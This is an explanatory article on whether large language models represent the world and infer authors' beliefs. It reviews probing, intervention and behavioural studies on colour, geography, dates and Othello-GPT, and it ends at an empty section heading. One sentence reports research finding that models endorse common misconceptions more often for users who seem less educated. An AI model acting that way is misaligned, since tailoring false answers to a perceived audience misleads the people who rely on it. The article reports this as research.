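# Evidence that large language models represent the world and infer what authors believe

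## The two claims and how they are tested

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Developers train these models on text and code, often trillions of words, and researchers disagree about what the models learn. One recurring claim is that LLMs form internal representations of the world that the text describes, such as what colour things are, where they are and which statements are true. The other is that LLMs infer what the writer of a text knows, believes and wants. People often conflate the two claims, though they require different evidence.

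### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the network computes the probability of every possible next token given the tokens before it, P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). For example, after "To be or not to", a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). During training, an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, to make that token slightly more probable. To generate text, a program picks a likely next token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

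The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Many layers then update these vectors with information from other tokens before the network makes its prediction. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can carry information about the class. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

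A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. To make an assistant, developers train it further, usually on sample conversations and then on human rankings of its answers. Because of this further training, called post-training, a finding about a base model may not hold for the assistant built from it.

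Training a language model to predict text can reward several kinds of knowledge. Some people conclude from the training procedure that a model can learn only which words follow which. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy because it confuses the training objective with a full account of what the system does. Knowing that the Earth is round helps to predict an encyclopaedia article, but not a pamphlet by someone who believes that the Earth is flat, where "sail west for long enough and you will" probably ends with "reach the edge". To predict both texts well, a model needs some sensitivity to who is writing. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models have this sensitivity or rely on cruder regularities.

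### Bowman's list

Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, put the two claims on one list. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, wrote the survey partly for lawmakers and scholars outside the field and took all its evidence from earlier work. One of the eight points is that LLMs "often appear to learn and use representations of the outside world". Bowman added that the models of the time seemed to do so "only weakly and sporadically", but that the evidence was clearest for the largest and newest of them, so that one should expect the effect to grow with scale. The list has seven entries:

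- The internal representations of colour words resemble the way people perceive colours.
- Models infer what the author of a document knows or believes, and use this to predict how the document goes on.
- Models keep track of the properties and places of objects in a story as it unfolds, and have similar representations of real geography.
- Models can at least sometimes explain how to draw an object that is new to them.
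- Models that learn a board game from lists of moves, without any picture of the board, come to represent the state of the board.
- Models can tell common misconceptions from facts, and often have well-calibrated internal estimates of how likely a claim is to be true.
- Models pass many tests of common sense, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test built on ambiguous pronouns.

Six of these entries are about the world, but the entry on authors, for which Bowman cites Jacob Andreas's 2022 paper on language models as models of agents, is about somebody's mind. A representation of the world is right when it matches the facts, whereas a representation of an author is right when it matches what that person believes, including any errors. Elsewhere in the survey, Bowman mentions a case where these two standards conflict. Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models were more likely to endorse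 common misconceptions when the user appeared to be less educated. An experimenter who checked only whether those answers were true would have missed the user's influence and concluded that the models lacked the facts.

Bowman set aside whether any of this deserves the word "understanding", a debate in which some linguists hold that text alone cannot give a system meaning. "World model" can also mean several things. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, recounts a scale that Andreas proposed, with the solar system as its example. At the bottom is a look-up table, a set of memorised answers. A map can show which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that too. Only a simulator that includes the forces can show what would happen if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Mitchell places the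 findings on geography near the map, so a layout of cities in a model's activations is a world model in a fairly modest sense. She places the tracking of events in stories near the orrery, and knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulation in LLMs.

For any experiment on either claim, three questions are worth keeping apart:

1. Can one read the information from the model's activations?
2. Does the model use that information when it predicts?
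3. Does the result hold in settings unlike the one where researchers found it?

Probes test whether the information is present in a model's activations, and interventions test whether the model uses it. Behavioural tests neither read nor change the activations and don't settle either question, but they are easy to run and to repeat with new models and wordings.

### Behavioural tests

In a behavioural test, a researcher writes inputs that seem to require a certain ability to answer correctly, runs the model on them and counts the right answers. Such a test can mislead because the model may answer correctly without having that ability.

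The drawing example on Bowman's list comes from a 2023 demonstration in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked a private version of GPT-4, with no training on images, to write code that draws a unicorn. They repeated the request at successive stages of training, and the drawings got better. A text-only model plausibly needs some information about how the parts of an animal fit together to place a horn, a head and four legs sensibly on a page. But it might also do much of the task by adapting code for drawing other animals from its training text, and an observer can't tell from the picture which happened. Bowman called the example "potentially cherry-picked" and warned that models can memorise particular examples, or strategies for a task, without the reasoning that would let them do the task robustly.

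The Winograd Schema Challenge was a much more careful attempt. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010, basing it on an example from Terry Winograd's thesis. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this, differing by only a word or two that changes what the pronoun refers to. The rules exclude pairs that can be solved by simple matching. A sentence about women, pills and pregnancy is excluded because pills cannot be pregnant, and one about whether a racecar or a school bus was going "fast" is excluded because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a fixed strategy such as choosing the nearest noun succeeds half the time.

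At the only contest, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on sixty related pronoun problems. By late 2019, a language model with extra training on such problems had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped develop the test, did not take this as proof of common sense. They concluded that they had been wrong to assume that a machine must resolve such pronouns the way people do. They also cite Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who attributed part of the success to lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and leakage from the training text. Bowman's list correctly describes the schemas as designed to contain no purely textual clues, but some sentences had them anyway.

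Later work supports the caution. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, reworded items from WinoGrande, a larger test on the same principle, so that the gap to fill came at the end of the sentence. Every model they tested did worse on the reworded items. The score of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 0.78 to 0.70 on WinoGrande, and from 0.88 to 0.66 on a sample of 100 original Winograd sentences. Guessing gives 0.50. Memorisation explains little of the drop, since none of the WinoGrande items were in the training data of one model family, and most of its models showed the same kind of drop. The scoring may explain some of it, because the original items were scored by the probability of the words after the gap, and the reworded items by the probability of the words that filled it. The drop therefore shows that the scores are sensitive to changes in the test, but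 is weaker evidence about the models' common sense. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, similarly found that language models did well on the standard benchmarks but often failed to generalise when the test changed slightly.

Better test design can make the evidence clearer. In early 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots advised walking, which leaves the car at home. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, pointed out that "drive" is also ambiguous evidence, since a model might favour driving whenever it is an option. They therefore paired each question with a version in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. Across 100 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 took the constraint into account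 almost every time it applied, but also acted on it in 18% of trials where it did not apply. The corresponding figures were 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4, and 96% and 10% for human raters. Of ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 99% and 12%, told the two versions apart as well as the raters did.

The same researchers tested seven open models at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. When the car wash was 100 metres away, six preferred walking. The seventh preferred driving, but it responded to distance in much the same way as the others and had a weaker preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. On a single question, it would have seemed to notice that the car has to come along. Li and colleagues make no claim about what any of the models compute internally. Paired questions cannot support such a claim, though they do rule out some of the simpler explanations.

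### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner explain the procedure with grammatical number. To find out whether a model carries the information that the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, a researcher

- collects sentences whose subjects have a known number;
- runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer;
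- fits the probe on some of the sentences, leaving the model itself unchanged;
- measures how often the probe is right on the rest.

The simplest probes are linear. They compute w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. If such a probe works, the property corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space, which researchers call a linear representation. For quantities such as a latitude or a date, the usual score is R², one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the quantity. A probe that predicts perfectly scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

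A probe's success may reflect the probe more than the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the known problems and proposed fixes. Probes can extract some information even from networks with random weights, so a trained model needs to be compared with an untrained one. A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words random labels, which a probe can only memorise, and subtracted the probe's score on these from its score on the real labels. For example, if a probe scored 90% on the real labels and 70% on the random ones, its "selectivity" would be 20 points. Linear probes tended to do well on this measure and more complex ones badly, but a simple probe can miss information that is encoded in a more complicated form.

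A probe may also find information that the model does not use. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, whose work Belinkov also reviews, trained models on data in which a linguistic property was useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues therefore draw only narrow conclusions from probes. High accuracy shows that the information is present, while low accuracy may mean that it is missing or that the probe is too weak. Neither result shows whether the model uses the information.

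### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Suppose a probe predicts where a town lies from a model's activations for the town's name. Some of that is possible from spelling alone, because names with certain endings cluster in certain countries. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a paper of October 2026, proposes a correction. The floor is the best score that a declared set of simple input features allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The headroom is the gap between them. With T for the quantity to predict, O for the simple features and I for the full input:

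floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Var(T | O) is the variation that remains in T once O is known, so the floor is the share of the variation that the simple features explain. U is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers. For example, if a probe has a score of 0.80, a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 1, then U = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. With a floor of 0.78, the same score would give U = 0.02 / 0.22, or about 0.09.

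If the probe scores at or below the floor, U is zero or negative, and the score is no evidence that the activations hold anything beyond the simple features. The representation may still be present. The activations may hold the information in a form that this probe cannot extract, or they may hold something beyond the simple features but have lost part of the information those features give.

Garg tested the method on small networks that pooled the results of several studies, a task for which one can calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. To weigh the studies correctly, the network had to infer how much the true effects varied between them. On data of a different kind, dominated by sampling noise, the probe score for the studies' total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information. U barely changed, going from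 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower probe score did not show that the representation had decayed.

The method is less exact with real language models. Garg estimates the floor by training predictors on surface features, such as short runs of letters or words, and sets the ceiling to 1 because nobody knows the true one. U comes out too low if the true ceiling is below 1, and too high if the floor is underestimated. The result depends heavily on which features count as simple, so Garg recommends declaring them before looking at any probe scores. The method also measures only information, not whether the model uses it.

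### Interventions

To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change the activations and observe the output. For grammatical number, they might give the model the words "The keys to the cabinet", after which a competent model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". They stop the computation at some layer, change the part of the activations that carries "plural" and let the remaining layers run. One method adds a vector to the activations, h′ = h + αv, where v is a direction that a probe has found and α sets the strength. Other methods erase the information or paste in activations from another sentence. If "is" now becomes more probable than "are", and the model's other predictions stay sensible, the information probably contributed to the original prediction. Karim Lasri and colleagues found in 2022 that erasing number information impairs a model's verb agreement.

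A large enough change to a network's activations will disrupt it whatever the direction, so a convincing experiment also tests other changes of the same size. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes this comparison using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into many separate features. Removing features that both the probe and the model used flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of random features or of features that only the probe used. The text stayed coherent throughout. Much of what a probe detects can therefore be a by-product that does not affect the output.

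*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch between probing and intervention in vision networks that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could recover the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations had no effect. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count there. An intervention that changes the answer therefore shows that the activations affect it, but not necessarily what they represent. An intervention that has no effect is also inconclusive, because the network may carry the same information elsewhere.

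Probes and interventions give the strongest evidence when used together, and a model's errors are a good case for using both. Suppose a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb. Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether the probe also finds "plural" in the model's activations, and then shifting those activations to "singular". If the model then produces a singular verb, its mistake was probably in how it represented the subject.

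### New settings

A network can do well on one set of examples for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because the malignant lesions in its data more often had a ruler beside them. A probe can similarly rely on phrases that happen to go with one answer. Researchers can make the test harder by fitting the probe on one kind of text and applying it to another, or by excluding certain constructions from the model's training data. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues that used the second method. The models had seen only sentences with the verb next to its subject, but they still made verbs agree with subjects many words away.

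Failure in a new setting is harder to interpret than success, because models often fail at a task and then manage it when the wording changes. In some cases, adding the instruction "think step by step" has been enough for models to solve whole classes of problems they had failed before. Bowman therefore considers positive results on well-designed measures much more reliable than negative ones.

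## Colours, places and dates

The first entry on Bowman's list concerns colour words. A model trained only on text cannot see colours or measure the distance from Rome to Paris. But people write about red and orange things in partly similar ways and mention neighbouring towns together, so text contains some information about how colours and places are arranged. Researchers have tested whether language models recover this arrangement by comparing it with the arrangement of the models' activations.

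### Colour and direction words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared colour words in three language models with human colour perception. The models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, learned to fill in missing words or spot replaced ones, not to predict the next word. The human data came from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. The researchers placed the samples in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space (lightness, red to green, blue to yellow) where the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They then recorded the models' activations for colour words in sentences such as "the skirt is red".

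The researchers first took the 18 most common colour words and checked whether words for similar-looking colours have similar activations. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if the two rankings of colour pairs agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on the template sentences and 0.26 on sentences from the web. RoBERTa reached 0.33, but only for colour words with no sentence around them, where scores varied widely between layers. These correlations are modest, but they disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. A linear probe then predicted each colour sample's position in colour space from the activations for the words people had used to name it. Its selectivity, with shuffled colours as the random labels, reached 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA.

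Much simpler methods did nearly as well. Statistics on which words occur within one to three words of each colour word gave a selectivity of 0.70 to 0.72 and a τ of 0.11 to 0.17. FastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, had a selectivity of 0.72 and a τ of 0.23. The average BERT layer had a τ of about 0.2, no better than FastText. Most of the resemblance to human colour space can therefore be recovered from how often words appear near each other. Abdou and colleagues also found that the match was worse for colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", and better for those that modify many different nouns.

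Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, ran a behavioural test designed so that memorised facts would not help. Their prompts showed a model small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with the position of the 1, such as "northeast". After seeing examples of some words, such as "north" and "east", the model had to label a grid that called for a word not in the examples, such as "south". The colour version of the test paired names with RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen.

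Web pages contain many tables of colour codes, so a model could have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the worlds. In a rotated world, "north" might mean the right-hand side of the grid, and then "south" must mean the left. In a third version they assigned the labels at random, which destroys the relations between them. If a model relies on these relations, it should do equally well in the original and rotated worlds, and badly in the random ones.

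GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, fitted this pattern. It labelled the new compass directions correctly 30% of the time in the original worlds, 29% in the rotated ones and 8% in the random ones. Guessing among the eight directions would give 13%. For colours, the figures were 23%, 21% and 11%, with 367 names to choose from and credit for partial answers such as "red" for "deep tuscan red". GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters did no better than guessing on the directions. GPT-3 was still wrong most of the time, but memorised codes cannot explain why it did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the original ones. Text often states the relations it needed, such as that south is the opposite of north.

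### Early work on geography

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard ran BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on short sentences such as "He lives in X", replacing X with the names of 3,527 cities. A linear probe then predicted each city's latitude and longitude. The average error was 3,077 km for the larger version of BERT and 4,498 km for GPT-2, compared with about 7,000 km when they shuffled the coordinates. A prediction that is off by 3,000 km is often on the right continent, but it tells us little more about where the city is.

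Here too, a simpler method did about as well as the language models. Word2Vec, an older technique that derives one fixed vector per word from the words around it, had an average error of 3,447 km with the linear probe. With a more flexible probe, its error was 2,612 km, lower than any language model's. Liétard and colleagues suggested that the geographical information comes from co-occurrence. Copenhagen and Malmö, for example, are in different countries but often appear together in text because people write about the bridge between them. Other cities appear together because they share a municipality or suffered the same natural disaster. A model might derive a rough map from many thousands of such mentions.

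### The maps in Llama 2

The best-known study of this kind used much larger models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six datasets of names. Three contain places, in the whole world, in the mainland United States and in New York City, and include natural features and buildings as well as towns. The other three contain historical figures with their year of death, songs, films and books with their release date, and *New York Times* headlines with their date of publication. The researchers ran each name through the base versions of Llama 2 and fitted linear probes to the activations at the name's last token. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the coordinates or dates that the probes account for, at 60% of the way through each model's layers:

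| Dataset | Names | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. They were clearly lower for Pythia, a family of smaller open models trained on about a seventh as much text. Nonlinear probes scored barely higher than linear ones. Putting a question about the place's location before its name made little difference, but adding ten random tokens lowered the scores.

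A linear probe can work well even if latitude has more than one direction in the activations. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data on places and release dates to look for richer structure in Llama 2 7B. The method fits flexible functions of the date, without assuming that the activations change in a straight line with it, and finds several that can be read from the activations. Together, these functions trace a curve through the activation space.

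Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own maps. Suppose a model has separate features for "in Norway", "in Kenya" and so on, but no information about where any country lies. A linear probe could weight each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results. It would place every town at the centre of its country and get a high R², but the geography would all have come from the probe's training data.

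To test this, they fitted probes without any places from one country and then applied them to places in that country. For each place, the error was the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For Llama 2 70B, leaving out a country raised the average error from 0.07 to 0.16. Leaving out a US state raised it from 0.12 to 0.19, and leaving out a New York City borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to random. Leaving out a century, decade or year reduced the accuracy of the probes for dates very little.

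Country labels alone cannot easily explain why the error for a left-out country was so far below 0.5. The probes tended to place such a country correctly relative to the others, but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitudes and longitudes. They conceded that the model might instead have broader labels that cross borders. For example, a "Scandinavian" feature would help a probe trained on Sweden and Denmark to place Norway.

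They also looked for signs that the model uses the information. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is one number. They found neurons whose activation varied with the location or date of whatever the text named, including one in Llama 2 7B whose activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers gave the model sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade, and fixed this neuron's activation at various values. They could change the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book, which is direct evidence that the neuron affects what the model predicts about dates, though from only three examples.

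The evidence on places is weaker. When Gurnee and Tegmark set one space neuron to zero, the model's predictions worsened most in descriptions of climate, often just before a code for a tropical climate type. When they did the same to another, predictions worsened most in sentences that were mostly about Europe, such as one calling Mount Elbrus the highest mountain in Europe. These neurons evidently matter for predictions that depend on location. But neurons that represented the categories "tropical" and "European", rather than map coordinates, would have much the same effect. Gurnee and Tegmark claimed to have found only basic ingredients of a world model, and left open how the model uses them.

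### What the names give away

About a quarter of the names in the world dataset include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and many New York entries contain a borough name or a number. To measure how much these clues help, Garg predicted the same coordinates and dates from counts of every run of two to four characters in a name. These predictors' score is the floor, and the table shows how much of the possible improvement over it the published probes achieve.

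| Dataset | Floor from spelling (R²) | Headroom recovered, 7B | Headroom recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

For the world and the United States, spelling accounts for half to two thirds of the published R². The probes still recover 63 to 77% of the headroom, so the activations contain a good deal of geographical information beyond the spelling of the names. For New York, the published scores of 0.22 and 0.36 lie below the floor or within its margin of error (0.29 to 0.37), so they are no evidence of geographical information beyond what the names provide. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model improved most on New York, and suggested that bigger models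 might represent individual cities in detail. Garg points out that a larger model might instead make better use of the clues in the names.

Of the results for dates, the one for songs, films and books is the most convincing. Its floor may be so low because each artist's works were either all in the training examples or all in the test, so spelling clues from one artist's titles didn't help with another's. But the model also received the artist's name, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and could date the song to within a decade or two just from knowing when Queen were active. For headlines, the smaller model recovers only a fifth of the headroom. Headlines often mention people and events that belong to a particular year, so much of the dating can be done from the words alone.

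### A map or similar texts

Garg's floor accounts for spelling but not for co-occurrence. A predictor given only letters has no access to the fact that Bergen is in Norway. A language model can learn this from text without learning where Norway is, so the recovered headroom may partly reflect knowledge of which places belong together. Older research makes this a serious possibility. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, cite evidence that word co-occurrence alone is enough to recover some properties of geographical maps. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh found the spatial structure of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, though, earlier studies of real geography covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Computing the floor from Word2Vec vectors instead of letters,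 on the same names, would show how much Llama 2 adds to co-occurrence.

A text-only model has to learn geography from text, so relying on co-occurrence doesn't rule out having a map. The model may have learned something like the positions of places, or it may only have similar activations for places that appear in similar texts. In the second case, its activations would match the map only as a by-product of matching patterns in language. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) raises this possibility for all findings of this kind.

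The two possibilities make different predictions for places whose distance from each other does not match the similarity of the texts about them. French Guiana is in South America, but many texts about it also concern France. Two villages on either side of a closed border may be a few kilometres apart but hardly ever appear in the same text. If the activations only reflect similarity between texts, a probe should tend to place French Guiana too close to Europe and the two villages too far apart. If the activations represent positions, the probe's errors should not lean in these directions. Leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data is a less decisive test, because neighbouring countries usually appear in similar texts as well.

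Researchers can also control what the model reads. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a square region 100 km wide with 1,024 places. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another. The places had arbitrary identifiers as names, so the spelling held no clues to their locations. The researchers chose the training pairs without regard to distance, so two places appearing in the same sentence was no clue to how far apart they were. The model could learn the layout only from the stated distances and bearings.

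After training on 80% of the pairs, the model gave distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%, and after training on 40% the error was only 2.6%. A nonlinear probe located places it had not been fitted on to within 1.2 km on average, compared with 39 km for the model before this training. The layout was visible even without a probe, since the distances between the activations for different places correlated strongly with the distances on the map.

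Language models can therefore combine local descriptions into a consistent layout, and co-occurrence counts cannot explain this case. This does not show that Llama 2 has done the same with ordinary text, which seldom gives exact distances and bearings, and certainly not for hundreds of thousands of pairs. Xia and colleagues did not analyse how the model uses the layout, and a further experiment suggests that it uses it poorly. They trained the model on shortest routes through a road network, and it then found the exact shortest route for 84% of new pairs of places. A probe could track its position along the route. But when the researchers replaced one road on a correct route with another, the model chose a valid next road in only 12% of cases.

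Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found directions in its activations for six spatial relations. In a space reduced to a few dimensions, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the sum of "above" and "right" almost matched the direction for "diagonally above and to the right" (a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). In the full activation space, the similarity was only 0.39. The researchers then changed the activations by adding one of the directions and had the model name the object's position. The answer matched the added direction in 74% of cases overall. It matched in every case for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 5% of cases for "behind".

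These prompts state the relation, so a probe may be detecting only the word "above" rather than a spatial relation. Adding the direction for "left" may also only make the word "left" more probable. A harder test would involve consequences that the prompt does not mention. If the added direction moves the cup from above the table to below it, the model should also answer that the table is above the cup. For geography, one could shift the activations for Rome northwards and check whether the model's predictions about the city's climate, its neighbouring cities and the length of a journey to Oslo all change to fit. A feature for a single word or region would be unlikely to produce all of these changes.

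## The Othello board

Many texts describe situations that, unlike the locations of cities, change from one sentence to the next, and a model would have to keep its representation up to date to predict these texts well. The best-known experiments on this use a board game so that the experimenters know the exact state of the "world" after every token. These experiments are the evidence for the entry on Bowman's list about models that learn a game from lists of moves.

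### The game and the model

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs in between then flip to the player's colour. The line may be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and a single move can flip discs along several lines. A player with no such move passes.

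The record of a game is a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5". It shows which squares have discs and, unless a player has passed, who placed each disc, but not each disc's current colour. Black may place a disc on move 5 that White flips on move 12 and Black flips back on move 21. The legal moves depend on the current colours, so finding them requires working out the effects of all the earlier moves.

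Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. It has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. Its input includes no explicit statement that there is a board, that C4 is next to B4 or that discs flip. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Another learned from human championship games, drawn from a set of about 140,000.

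On new games, the main version's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the model had memorised sequences of moves, the researchers retrained it without the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible openings. The error rate was 0.02%. Memorised sequences can't explain this, but simple rules about small areas of the board might, since the omitted games contain much the same local patterns as the others.

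### Reading and editing the board

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues fitted a probe that predicts from the activations whether the square is black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than their 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, had an error rate of 1.7% in the best layer, compared with best-layer rates of 25.4% on the untrained network and 9.4% on the championship version.

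Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recalls being unimpressed by this. The activations might contain only a compressed list of the moves, and a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to learn to compute the board from that list by itself. The probes' failure on the untrained network is evidence against this explanation, but it isn't decisive, because an untrained network may keep the moves in a form that is harder to use.

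The researchers also edited the board in the activations. To change a white disc on E6 to black, for instance, they would adjust the activations in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black and every other square as before, and then run the next layer. In an example they describe, that layer restored the original colour, so they repeated the edit in several successive layers. If N moves are legal on the edited board, the model's N most probable moves should be exactly those. Each illegal move in the model's top N counts as one error, as does each legal move missing from it.

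Over 1,000 positions, the edited model made an average of 0.12 errors per position when judged against the edited board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards, which legal play can never produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model had never seen a game that led to such a board, so it could not have memorised which moves follow. Its predictions evidently depend on the square colours represented in its activations.

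### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were right for 99.6% of squares in the best layer, compared with 75.0% with the "black" and "white" labels.

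Suppose a direction v in the activations stands for "mine" on E6. If the disc there is black, the activations shift along v when it is Black's turn and along −v when it is White's. A linear probe for "black" would need to reverse its weights after every move, but its weights are fixed, so the two cases cancel out. A nonlinear probe can combine whose turn it is with whether the disc is "mine", which would explain why the earlier nonlinear probes succeeded.

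Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and both players follow the same rules. If every disc on a board changed colour, Black's legal moves would become White's. A model that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" therefore needs only one set of rules for finding legal moves, instead of separate sets for Black and White. Nanda and colleagues also found that some of the model's attention heads, which pass information between tokens, read only from the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only from the opponent's.

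Editing the board also became simpler. Adding the "mine" direction for a square to the activations at each layer was enough to turn its disc from "theirs" into "mine". This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. A linear probe is too simple to compute the board from a list of moves, so this result answers Mitchell's objection. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed, and Mitchell was impressed.

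### What the moves give away

A probe could get many squares right without any information about flips, because in most positions a disc has the colour of whoever placed it. Garg's floor and ceiling work especially well here because the moves determine the board completely, so the ceiling is exactly 1. For the floor, Garg used the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, together with how long ago each move was made. Predictors with only this information are right for about 80% of squares, compared with 46% for always answering "empty". The gap between the floor and the ceiling is exactly what information about flips adds.

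| Labels | Floor without flips | Linear probe | Headroom recovered, linear | Nonlinear probe | Headroom recovered, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.98 | 92% |

The linear black/white probe does worse than a predictor that ignores flips, so its accuracy of 0.74 is no evidence that the model tracks the board. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers nearly all of the headroom. Garg fitted these probes on fewer positions than the original studies used, which lowers some scores. Li and colleagues reported a nonlinear black/white accuracy of about 98%, which would correspond to roughly 90% of the headroom, compared with 45% for Garg's nonlinear probe.

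Garg notes that a predictor with rough rules of thumb for flips would raise the floor and so reduce the headroom recovered. This does not settle how the model itself works out the flips.

### Seven models without probes

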